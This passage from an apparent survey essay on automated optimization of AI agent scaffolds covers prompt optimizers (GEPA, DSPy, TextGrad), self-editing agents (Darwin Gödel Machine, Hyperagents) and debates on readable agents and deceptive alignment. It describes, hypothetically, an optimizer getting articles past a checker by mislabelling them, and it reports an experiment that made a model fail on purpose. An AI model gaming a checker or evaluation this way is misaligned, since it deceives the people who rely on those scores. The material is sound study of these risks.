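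The fixed checker can cause a different problem. Suppose the planner adds newspaper articles and the checker deletes them. The optimizer could resolve this conflict by instructing the planner to leave newspapers out, but that edit may lower the score if the scorer's rubric rewards a range of viewpoints. The optimizer can't loosen the checker, but it can still gain points by getting the articles past it, for example by having the search tool label them as research reports. One module would then be defeating the purpose of another because doing so raises the score.

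The developer still has good reason to protect the checker, because an optimizer that could edit it might make it accept everything. Other developers let the optimizer change more. *HERO* (2026) describes Lee and colleagues' method as searching over prompts, memory, control flow across several calls and self-verification. With that much freedom, an optimizer could show the planner how many calls are left, or give the planner and the checker the same standard for sources.

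An optimizer may fail to resolve a conflict between parts of a scaffold even when it can edit all of them. In the scaffold that Lin and colleagues optimized, the memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent towards the same final verification, so it wastes turns on repeated checks in long tasks. On hard tasks, a guard in its shell tool also ends the work too early. The optimizer could have edited all of these parts. Lin and colleagues attribute the outcome partly to the mix of tasks. Of the 89 tasks, 55 were of medium difficulty, and the search settled on a compromise that suited those 55.

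The fixed parts also influence how the optimizer changes the others. The same scaffold gained 7.3 percentage points at the reasoning setting used during the search, but only 2.3 at the settings just above and just below it. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to step and time limits that suited the original setting.

### Supervising steps or results

The list also shows which parts were optimized for a final score, which affects how far readers can trust their labels. In 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, described a spectrum of machine-learning systems from *process-based* to *outcome-based*. A process-based system divides a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. An outcome-based system is optimized end to end, and people supervise only the final results.

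Ought gives a question-answering example that is close to the report-writing agent. In the process-based version, developers train separate networks to write search queries, extract passages and summarize them, using demonstrations or feedback for each step. In the outcome-based version, one network learns to turn questions into answers. An intermediate version keeps the separate steps but trains the query writer on ratings of the final answer. The report-writing agent is also intermediate, because the score of the finished report shapes three prompts, while the developer judges the checker by how well it checks.

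Ought preferred process-based systems because they can work on tasks where outcomes are unavailable, such as forecasting decades ahead, and because they have no outcome measure to game. But it thought developers would find end-to-end optimization hard to resist. A developer can start with meaningful steps, then adjust every component to raise one overall metric. The result almost always scores better on that metric, but the adjustments change what each component means until nobody can interpret it on its own.

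Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks looks like a model of how a game proceeds. But training optimizes all three together for reward and consistency with one another, so the network that looks like a model needn't represent the game in a form people would recognize.

Something similar could happen in a scaffold. Suppose a second round of searching tends to improve reports, and an optimizer that can edit the checker's prompt tells it to reject every first draft. The score rises, but a rejection no longer means that the draft has a fault. Anyone who read the new prompt could see this, so the change is easier to catch than in MuZero. If the optimizer trained the shared weights instead, the checker could learn to reject every first draft without any change to its prompt.

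The modules of such an agent may work together better than before, so losing their separate meanings doesn't necessarily make the agent less coherent. Ought's ideal has the opposite weakness. If developers optimize each component only for its own local role, no score measures whether two roles clash (the first condition on the checklist fails), so people have to find clashes themselves.

Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems could keep themselves process-based. One component might propose changing some weights because the change improves overall results, even though it makes the system less modular. A second component would review the reasoning and reject the proposal, because every component must have a clear role that makes sense independently of the global objective. Ought conceded that this works only for individual systems, and only if there is a fairly sharp distinction between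 components with clear roles and those without.

A commenter asked why a system's maintainers would add such a rule, since in any real deployment they would face strong pressure to optimize end to end for the outcome. The commenter thought modularity was more likely to survive because it is cheap. For example, a company building a robotic arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network and share the cost of training them with many other users. According to another comment, maintainers also have their own reason to be cautious, because a system tuned only for outcomes may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

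Lin and colleagues' restrictions fit the commenter's view fairly well. The read-only files protect the measurement, and the separate component files make it easier to attribute results and undo edits. The restrictions also keep the scaffold modular, but for engineering convenience. Nothing requires a component to keep its original role.

### Christiano and Habryka on readable agents

A year later, two people who work on AI safety disagreed about whether developers would keep building agents from readable steps. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI when their models solve tasks that people understand and pass along the results in an understandable form. Such an agent takes steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, and its developers needn't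 specify a measurable target that it could game. He thought these agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

Christiano also argued that better scaffolds let developers reach a given level of capability with weaker models. He considered this safer because he thought the risk of *deceptive alignment* increases with the complexity of whatever developers optimize end to end. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.

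Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this described only one way of building agents, and probably not the one that would win. He expected developers to train agents with more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, so that more planning would happen inside the model. He called this one of the worst ways for AI to develop if people want to align it. He also doubted that readable decomposition worked yet, and said he knew of no fair example in which delegating subproblems to separate model calls beat good prompting.

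Another commenter offered the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had shown that removing parts of its scaffold hurt its performance. Habryka agreed that it was a good example, but he suspected that outsiders built elaborate scaffolds because they couldn't train the models, and that OpenAI would mostly use reinforcement learning instead.

Christiano guessed that end-to-end optimization would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents work, probably a smaller one than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Habryka's best guess was that end-to-end optimization would make a big difference. Christiano then revised his post to clarify that its safety claims covered better scaffolding but not better ways of optimizing agents end to end.

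### Goals stored as text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a stronger case for what they call language agents. These agents keep their goals, beliefs and plans in plain-language files, and the surrounding program determines how the model uses each file. A developer who wants red Lego bricks on top of blue ones can state that goal in words. In an earlier experiment, researchers rewarded a robot for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent whose goal is to open chests should also understand that keys are only a means, and stop collecting them when it has enough. People can also read any dangerous plan it makes.

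They estimate what this is worth by adjusting figures from Joseph Carlsmith, who put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, given human-level general AI, at about 10%. That figure is the product of four probabilities: roughly, that AI systems which don't seek power are hard to build, that the ones people build do seek it, that people fail to stop them, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the first three:

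0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005

A milder adjustment gives about 1.9%. The stated conclusion is a reduction of about one order of magnitude, but the two calculations imply reductions of 200-fold and roughly fivefold. The result depends heavily on the size of the adjustments, and the calculations provide no independent evidence for them.

The argument depends on which parts the optimizer can change. The program has to keep enforcing the files' roles, and an optimizer with access to the control flow could change that enforcement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the model would find it hard to promote secret goals, because it doesn't know how the agent around it works and its weights stay fixed while the agent runs. But *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers increasingly train frontier models with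 specific scaffolds in the loop, so the weights may already be adapted to a scaffold even if they stay fixed during the search.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to attract investment because they are capable, easy to use and easy to understand. They conceded that these agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation. Developers would have an incentive to put more resources into agents trained by reinforcement learning if those agents outperformed language agents.

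### Predictions that evidence can check

Christiano and Habryka set no deadlines and specified no experiments. The right-hand column gives one reasonable test for each prediction.

| Prediction | Test |
|---|---|
| Christiano: the gap between instant answers and answers with written reasoning, tools or decomposition will keep growing. | Score successive models on the same tasks in each mode. |
| Christiano, 50%: splitting a task between calls that each see only part of the context will clearly help, by about as much as written reasoning does. | Give one model the same computing budget with the full context and with split calls. |
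| Christiano: end-to-end optimization will add little, probably less than RLHF. Habryka: it will add a lot. | Compare one model and scaffold before and after end-to-end training on held-out tasks, with the gain from RLHF as the yardstick. |
| Christiano: models trained end to end on task performance will still use steps, subtasks and tools that people can at least superficially follow. Habryka, tentatively: the code they write for subproblems will become less readable. | Ask people to explain each step in run records from before and after training. |
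| Habryka: written reasoning will become less faithful as models improve, because more of the reasoning will happen inside them. | Alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. |

Christiano partly agreed with the last prediction. He expected written reasoning to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, because better models can answer them in a single step. A test to distinguish the two views therefore has to use questions near the limit of what each model can do. His prediction about readable steps could also come true even if the steps don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer, because it only requires that people can superficially follow them.

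The third prediction is about training the weights. A search that rewrites prompts or control code can also be end-to-end, but it produces text that people can read. A large gain from such a search wouldn't show that Habryka was right about training, and it might even support Christiano's view that better scaffolds can produce much of the improvement.

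## Optimizing prompts within a fixed program

Prompt optimizers rewrite each module's instructions, and some also choose worked examples to include with them. The control flow stays as the developer wrote it.

### DSPy, MIPRO and TextGrad

*DSPy* (2023) introduced the idea of compiling a language-model program. A developer declares what each module takes in and returns (for example, it takes a question and some notes and returns a report) and writes the control flow as ordinary code. A compiler then produces the prompts, keeping those that score best on a metric the developer supplies. In the original experiments, simple programs compiled this way beat systems with hand-written prompts.

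A compiler can collect worked examples by running the whole program on training questions and saving each module's inputs and outputs from successful runs. A set of search queries becomes an example for the planner if the final report was good, even though nobody judged the queries.

MIPROv2, an optimizer for such programs, searches over instructions and examples together. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran it with 18 candidate instructions and 18 candidate sets of examples. If each of the report-writing agent's four modules had that many, there would be 18 × 18 = 324 prompts per module and about 11 billion combinations. MIPROv2 tries a small fraction of them, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which to try next. Because it tests prompts together, it can find a planner prompt and a checker prompt that work well as a pair. But it drafts the candidates before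 combining them, so it can't write a new checker prompt to suit a promising planner prompt.

TextGrad passes written criticism backwards through the calls, much as neural network training passes gradients backwards through layers. For the report-writing agent, a model would criticize the finished report, turn that into criticism of the notes behind it, and continue back to the planner. The optimizer then revises each prompt using the criticism that reaches it. This can give an early module specific advice, but the advice may get worse on the way. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes failures that depend on how many calls the feedback crosses, and proposes adjusting modules locally instead. *TextResNet* (2026) still passes feedback backwards but separates it into signals for different modules.

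### One round of GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also learns from written feedback, but it keeps a pool of competing versions. A candidate is a complete set of prompts for the program. The developer supplies training tasks for generating feedback and validation tasks for comparing candidates. Both belong to the search set, since the optimizer uses both to make its choices. Each round has five steps:

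1. Sample a candidate from the pool.
2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks, three in the published experiments, and record what each module did.
3. Take the next module in rotation, and have a model read the records and feedback and rewrite that module's prompt.
4. Run the edited candidate on the same batch, and discard it unless its average score rises.
5. Score a surviving child on every validation task and add it to the pool.

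When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation tasks.

The feedback can contain much more information than the score. For a program that searches Wikipedia, Agrawal and colleagues had the feedback list the relevant documents still missing after each search. The model that rewrites the prompt has to do *credit assignment*, which means working out which module or step was responsible for a good or bad final result. It is also instructed to write down specialized facts about the task and any strategy that generalizes.

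In the first step, the sampling rule favours candidates that are best on many individual tasks, whatever their average. Let S<sub>k</sub>(i) be the score of candidate k on validation task i. The best candidates on that task are

P(i) = {k : S<sub>k</sub>(i) = max<sub>j</sub> S<sub>j</sub>(i)}.

GEPA keeps every candidate that belongs to at least one of these sets, then removes those that another candidate dominates (better on some task and worse on none). For each candidate that remains, let f(k) be the number of tasks on which it is among the best. The probability of choosing it as the next parent is

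Pr(k) = f(k) / Σ<sub>j</sub> f(j).

Suppose GEPA can edit all four prompts of the report-writing agent, including the checker's, and has three candidates. A is the original, B has a new planner prompt, and C has a new writer prompt. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Speed cameras | School meals | Heat pumps | Flood insurance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
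| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

A ties for best on school meals, but B dominates it, so A drops out. B is best on three tasks and C on one, so their selection probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. An optimizer that always edited the candidate with the best average would never return to C, although C's writer may have learned something useful from how flood insurance differs from the other tasks.

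Suppose GEPA samples B when the checker's prompt is due for revision. B averages 0.60 on three training questions. In the records, the checker deletes newspaper articles that the planner requested, and according to the feedback, the reports leave out residents' views. The model rewrites the checker's prompt to accept newspapers as evidence of opinion but not of fact. The average on the same three questions rises to 0.70, so the child, D, joins the pool. If D scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 on the validation tasks, it dominates B and takes over its 3/4 probability of being sampled.

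GEPA can also merge two lineages. C and D both descend from A and score higher on average, but they differ from A in different prompts. A merged candidate would take its planner and checker from D and its writer from C. Those three prompts have never run together, so GEPA has to test the combination.

Merging had mixed results in the published experiments. It raised the average score over six benchmarks from 65.22 to 66.36 with the commercial model GPT-4.1 mini, but lowered it from 54.85 to 52.40 with the small open model Qwen3 8B. On a benchmark that tests following exact instructions, Qwen's score fell from 38.61 to 28.23, below the 36.90 it had before any optimization. Agrawal and colleagues blame the timing of the merges and the share of the budget given to them. Prompts from separate lineages may also have worked badly together, which the experiments don't rule out.

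The sampling rule has better support. With Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, GEPA gained 12.44 points over the unoptimized programs. Always editing the best candidate gained 6.05, and keeping the top four gained 5.11.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that runs several attempts at a task and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. Both methods started from the same programs and the model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark.

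| Benchmark | Task | Unoptimized | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Follow exact instructions about the output | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | Find the documents needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Use an outside model without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
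| AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve varied mathematics problems | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about six points higher than GRPO on average, and it scored higher on five of the six benchmarks. Most of its lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the program searches repeatedly. GRPO scored higher on AIME, which has only 30 problems, each attempted five times.

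The GEPA paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO counts only the rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompts, which was 678 on IFBench. Over the full runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. It used most of them to score candidate prompts on validation tasks rather than to learn from failures.

The two methods also received different feedback, since GEPA's proposer could read which documents a search had missed, while GRPO received only a numerical score. The results therefore favour the combination of written feedback and prompt editing, but don't show how much each contributes. GRPO trained a small set of added weights rather than the model's own, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because a similar gap remained when all the weights were trained on a two-search version of HoVer. A longer GRPO run might have narrowed the gap.

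On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA was compared only with other prompt optimizers. It raised the average score from 53.03 to 65.22, while MIPROv2 reached 58.67 and TextGrad reached 59.14.

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that prompt optimization alone typically can't match the gains from changing the weights. Agrawal is one of the paper's lead authors. Their experiments allowed reinforcement learning up to 1,500 steps, against 500 in the GEPA comparison, and used different tasks. When they optimized a system's prompts and weights together, nearly all the improvement in mathematics came from the weights, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 47.2%. This is consistent with GRPO's win on AIME, but Tiwari and colleagues connect the result to the starting model's poor instruction-following.

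The ranking also depends on the prompt optimizer. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) compared MIPROv2 with the version of GRPO that Agrawal and colleagues used for programs with several modules. GRPO did slightly better on average, though not in every case, and using both methods worked best. Agrawal is also an author of this paper, so an independent comparison of GEPA with reinforcement learning would be valuable.

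Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, independently tested GEPA on two newer models, without a reinforcement-learning arm. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. On HotpotQA it improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the one-line prompt it had started from. But Giummarra and colleagues supplied the relevant documents along with some irrelevant ones, so there were no searches to improve. Their result suggests that a short prompt can be enough for a capable model when it is given the evidence. The result has little bearing on GEPA's 20-point gain on a program that had to find the evidence.

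### Whether optimized prompts share an aim

The winning HotpotQA prompts for GPT-4.1 mini are a useful test because the program resembles part of the report-writing agent. One module summarizes the results of a first search, another writes a second query, a third summarizes the new results, and a fourth answers the question. Each module's prompt started as a one-line list of inputs and outputs.

GEPA's prompt for the first summarizer describes it as one step in a larger question-answering system. It includes instructions to report names, dates and connections that will help later modules write follow-up queries, and not to give a final answer. The query writer is instructed to seek documents that the first search missed but the answer requires. The two modules' instructions now serve the same end. With only its original prompt, the summarizer might leave out a name that seems irrelevant to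 its summary, and the query writer would then have nothing to search for.

The other two prompts fit together less well. The second summarizer still has its original one-line prompt. The answer module's prompt describes its inputs as "two independently generated summaries" and treats agreement between them as the main evidence. But in a published example, the second summarizer's "context" input appears to contain the first summary. If it does, the second summary could repeat an error from the first, and the answer module would treat the repetition as confirmation. The answer module's prompt also lets it overrule the summaries with its own knowledge, so better summaries won't necessarily change the answer.

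This mistake may come from the limited information given to the rewriting model. In the GEPA paper's description, this model receives the program's trajectory, but in the pseudocode it receives only the trace of the module being revised. If the pseudocode is accurate, the model gets information about the other modules only through that module's inputs and the feedback. That is probably enough for revising the query writer, because the feedback lists the missing documents, but the answer module's inputs don't show how the program produced the second summary.

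A model that reads whole runs can therefore write a common aim into several prompts, as in the first two HotpotQA prompts. The prompts alone don't show that the modules would keep working towards an answer if, for instance, the second search returned nothing, and a benchmark score doesn't measure such cases separately.

### Conflicts that prompt optimization can and can't remove

GEPA meets several conditions on the checklist for the conflict between the planner and the checker. It accepts edits based on the result of the whole run, and both modules act within one scored rollout. If their disagreement uses up searches and makes the report worse, an edit to either prompt could raise the score. Edits are also cheap to find, since running GEPA with GPT-4.1 mini on all six benchmarks cost $86.

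A reversed version of the experiment shows that scoring prompts by their results can expose conflicts between instructions. Agrawal and colleagues rewarded GEPA for making GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems, while requiring the prompt to keep describing the task correctly. GEPA added irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins next to a strict rule about the format of the answer. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder from the format rule instead of giving an answer. The format rule alone had not caused such a drop. Repairing a harmful combination is harder than finding one, but a search that can find this conflict has some chance of removing a similar one when it is rewarded for correct answers.

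Editing one prompt at a time rules out some repairs that require two prompts to change together. Suppose the best repair is for the planner to label newspaper articles "opinion" and for the checker to keep any article with that label, which would raise the reports' score from 0.70 to 0.80. The checker still deletes the articles if only the planner changes, and no article has the label if only the checker changes. Either edit alone leaves the score at 0.70, so GEPA discards it unless it happens to score higher on the small batch. Merging doesn't help, because both edits would first have to survive separately. MIPROv2 could test both changes together, but only if it had happened to draft them. The earlier repair, in which the checker accepts newspapers as evidence of opinion, avoids the problem because it needs only one new prompt.

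Selection also does little to keep prompts consistent. GEPA retains the best candidate on each task, which helps it explore but also means that it builds new prompts from specialized ones. The proposer adds lessons to these prompts, and the score doesn't reward deleting old ones. *ESPO* (2026), which presents a rival optimizer, found that GEPA's prompt for HotpotQA grew to 2,845 characters, while its own optimizer's prompt reached comparable accuracy with 1,008. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a GEPA prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, largely through lessons from particular tasks, and its gains didn't carry over to later tasks. Two rules in such a long list can contradict each other on a question that never came up in the search.

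Conflicts in the code remain, such as the one between the planner and the twenty-call limit. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of methods for optimizing agent workflows, concludes that tuning prompts can't supply missing structure, such as a validation step or a rule that sends different questions down different paths. *Maestro* (2025) likewise concludes that changes to prompts and settings can't reliably fix structural faults, including poor handling of stored information. That conclusion favors the paper's own optimizer, which also edits the program's structure, but the call limit is a simple case where it holds.

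GEPA's cycle of reading runs and proposing edits also works on code. In *Beneath the Surface*, GEPA could edit a whole coding agent, and the final agent included changes to the code that runs shell commands. But in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, GEPA produced no valid candidates in the first phase of the experiment when it had access to the agent's code, while the version restricted to prompts produced at least one.

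## Searching over agent designs

Methods that rewrite a scaffold's code can change which modules exist, what input each one receives, and when the run stops. In the report-writing agent, such a method could replace the checker with a few lines of ordinary code.

### Sampling, testing and archiving

Most of these methods use a loop that El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, set out in general form:

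1. Start an archive with a few known designs and their scores.
2. Choose which archived designs to show the proposer.
3. Have the proposer write a new design as code, and fix it if it doesn't run.
4. Score the new design on the search set.
5. Add the design and its score to the archive, and go back to step 2.

When the budget runs out, the developer normally deploys the design with the best score.

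*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), or ADAS, introduced this kind of search over agents written as code. A fixed "meta-agent" proposed each new design after receiving every earlier design and its score.

*AFlow* (2024) searches for workflows using Monte Carlo tree search. Each node in the tree is a complete workflow, written as code that connects model calls, and each child is an edited copy of its parent. In every round, the search picks a promising node, has a model edit it, runs the child on validation tasks, and records whether the edit helped. The next edit of the same parent can use that record.

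ADAS rests on the assumption that a proposer writes better designs after seeing earlier ones. El and colleagues tested this by varying step 2. GPT-4o wrote 30 designs per run, and GPT-3.5 did the tasks. The archive began with seven standard designs, such as a vote among several answers or a debate between copies of a model. The table gives held-out scores for the design that did best on the search set, averaged over three runs.

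| Designs shown to the proposer | Reading (DROP) | Multilingual maths (MGSM) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, best standard design | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs, as in ADAS | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven standard designs | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

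A proposer that saw every earlier design did worse than one that saw none. Most of the difference comes from the maths benchmark, and on the other three it is under two points. El and colleagues recommend showing the proposer the best designs so far. This gave slightly higher scores on the search set, but did no better on held-out questions than showing it no earlier designs. Thirty rounds of such a search amount to thirty separate attempts. Choosing the best of them is a much weaker kind of selection than the gradual removal of faults that coherence arguments describe.

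The designs also resembled each other. El and colleagues compared which questions each one answered correctly and found a lot of overlap, especially among designs descended from the best earlier ones. Depending on the method, 94% to 96% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 90 designs from three runs, but this is weak evidence of variety, because 90 guesses at a four-option question will usually include the right answer. Low variety weakens selection because the optimizer can't use scores to select against a flaw that every candidate shares, such as a conflict between its planner and its checker.

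### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for real agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests on coding benchmarks.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent is both proposer and executor. It solves programming tasks, and it also edits its own code. The first agent was a language model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The search ran for 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each:

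1. Sample a parent from the archive.
2. Have a model read the parent's code and the records of its benchmark runs, and describe one improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code, which creates the child.
4. Test the child on coding tasks, and archive it if it can still edit code.

The child enters the archive even if it scores below its parent, whereas GEPA would discard it.

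The sampling rule favours agents with high scores and few children. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes it in words, and *Hyperagents*, a follow-up to DGM, gives the formula for a similar rule. An agent with score α<sub>i</sub> and n<sub>i</sub> working children has the weight

w<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>mid</sub>)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n<sub>i</sub>),

where α<sub>mid</sub> is the average of the three best scores in the archive. Its chance of becoming the next parent is its share of the total weight. Here is an archive of four agents with invented scores.

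| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.12 | 15% |
| B | 0.45 | 1 | 0.25 | 30% |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.38 | 46% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | 9% |

C is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, although two agents have higher scores, because the search has never used it as one. Even D has a fair chance of being chosen.

Full tests are expensive, so each child agent first attempted 10 tasks, and the better ones attempted more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, only agents that solved over 40% of 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two attempted the full 200.

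DGM raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%, measured on tasks that the search itself used. The resulting agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, which is better evidence because Polyglot played no part in that agent's evolution. In a separate search on Polyglot, DGM raised the score from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, a gain of 24 points. On the whole benchmark, where most tasks were new, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points.

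The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the original scored 23.0% and the evolved one 33.0%.

Keeping weak agents seems to have helped. In the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent at iterations 4 and 56, but in both cases its descendants later beat every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues also ran two other versions, which both did worse. One had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. In the other, the original agent made all the edits.

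DGM couldn't edit the archive, the sampling rule, the benchmarks or the models' weights. According to *Hyperagents*, it also couldn't edit the handwritten prompt behind step 2. In that prompt, a model is shown one failed task, including the hidden tests, and must propose an improvement that would help with any code base. So a person supplied some of the generality that selection should produce under the coherence argument.

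### Scoring a lineage

DGM treats a good benchmark score as a sign that an agent is worth editing further. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing DGM's estimate for each agent with the best score among its descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was only 0.285, with agents weighted by how many tests they had taken.

Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), scores whole lineages. It takes an agent together with all its descendants, which biologists call a clade, and pools their test results:

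lineage score = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade.

Suppose agent A passes 12 of its 20 tests and its descendants pass 15 of 60, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 36 of 60. A's own score is higher (0.60 against 0.40), but HGM is more likely to edit B because B has the higher lineage score, which pools an agent's tests with its descendants' (44/80 = 0.55 against 27/80 ≈ 0.34).

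To choose which agent to edit, HGM draws a random number for each one from a probability distribution centred near its lineage score, and picks the agent with the highest number. Lineages with few tests have wide distributions, so their agents are sometimes picked, which lets HGM collect more data on those lineages. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out.

HGM also runs one test at a time, so it can abandon a weak agent after a few failures. Its rule for adding agents allows about 55 agents by the 800th test, whereas testing each agent on all 60 tasks would allow only 13 in the same number of tests.

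The lineage score correlated at 0.778 with the best later result after Wang and colleagues removed the tests most closely tied to that result. When every agent counts equally, the advantage over DGM is smaller, 0.512 against 0.406. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, HGM reached 56.7% and DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. HGM used 517 hours of processor time and DGM 1,231, though some of the difference came from HGM running edits and tests in parallel. A longer search on all 500 tasks raised the share of tasks solved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the share rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

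A lineage score might select against conflicts between modules before they lower an agent's own score. Two versions of the report-writing agent could have equal scores even though one has a planner and a checker that undo each other's changes. If most later edits to that version fail because of this conflict, its lineage score falls and HGM edits it less often. This is speculative, since Wang and colleagues didn't measure conflicts between modules.

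Any pressure toward coherence would come only from benchmark results. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing exactly how well an agent's descendants can perform is enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, but they assume that only the final agent's score on repeatable tests matters. Even this ideal optimizer would not select against inconsistencies that don't affect that score.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

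DGM can get better at editing itself because its benchmark and its self-editing both require programming. As *Hyperagents* points out, an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at changing its own code. A hyperagent is therefore a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

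The search can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and the number of model calls. The model, the tasks, the scorer and the total number of iterations stay fixed, partly so that agents can't game the evaluation. In the main experiments, the sampling rule is fixed too.

One set of runs combined predicting whether conferences accepted research papers with writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. After 100 iterations, the median held-out accuracy on papers had risen from 0 to 0.71, and the robot score from 0.060 to 0.372. The first gain is smaller than it looks, because the original agent scored 0 for answering in the wrong format, and a coin toss would have scored about 0.5. DGM reached 0.59 and 0.348 after people rewrote its improvement prompt for these two jobs, and the difference from the hyperagents wasn't statistically significant. The hyperagents' editable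 procedure did at least as well without anyone customizing it.

The meta agents added code to track scores across generations, and a memory for their successors. In one entry, they wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at predicting acceptances, at 63%, but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced at 61%. In another, they wrote that a later version had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The next edit set explicit criteria for rejection. With these notes, the optimizer could distinguish between rejecting too many papers and accepting too many, whereas the scores alone would have shown only that accuracy had fallen.

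*Hyperagents* then tested the evolved meta agents on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When the meta agents were held fixed for 50 iterations, the original produced a median improvement of 0 and the evolved ones produced 0.62, starting from the same task agent. But when the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs that started from scratch reached 0.61, and runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64. This difference wasn't statistically significant either, so the evolved procedure may mainly save time.

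### A proposer that reads every earlier run

Lee and colleagues' *Meta-Harness* lets the proposer choose what to build on instead of using a sampling rule. The proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. It uses ordinary shell commands to search the code, scores and full traces (prompts, tool calls and outputs) of earlier runs, because they contain far more text than a model can read at once. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files before each round of proposals.

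This helps with credit assignment. In a search on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, two early candidates each combined a code fix with new prompt wording, and both scored worse than the starting scaffold. The proposer identified the shared wording as the likely cause and tested the fixes separately. After more failures, it tried adding something new while leaving the existing parts alone, and this edit became the best candidate of the run. An optimizer that can compare traces in this way is more likely to find parts that interfere with each other, but the winning edit worked around the existing parts instead of reconciling them.

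Lee and colleagues tested the method in three task areas.

| Task area | Points of comparison | Optimized scaffold |
|---|---|---|
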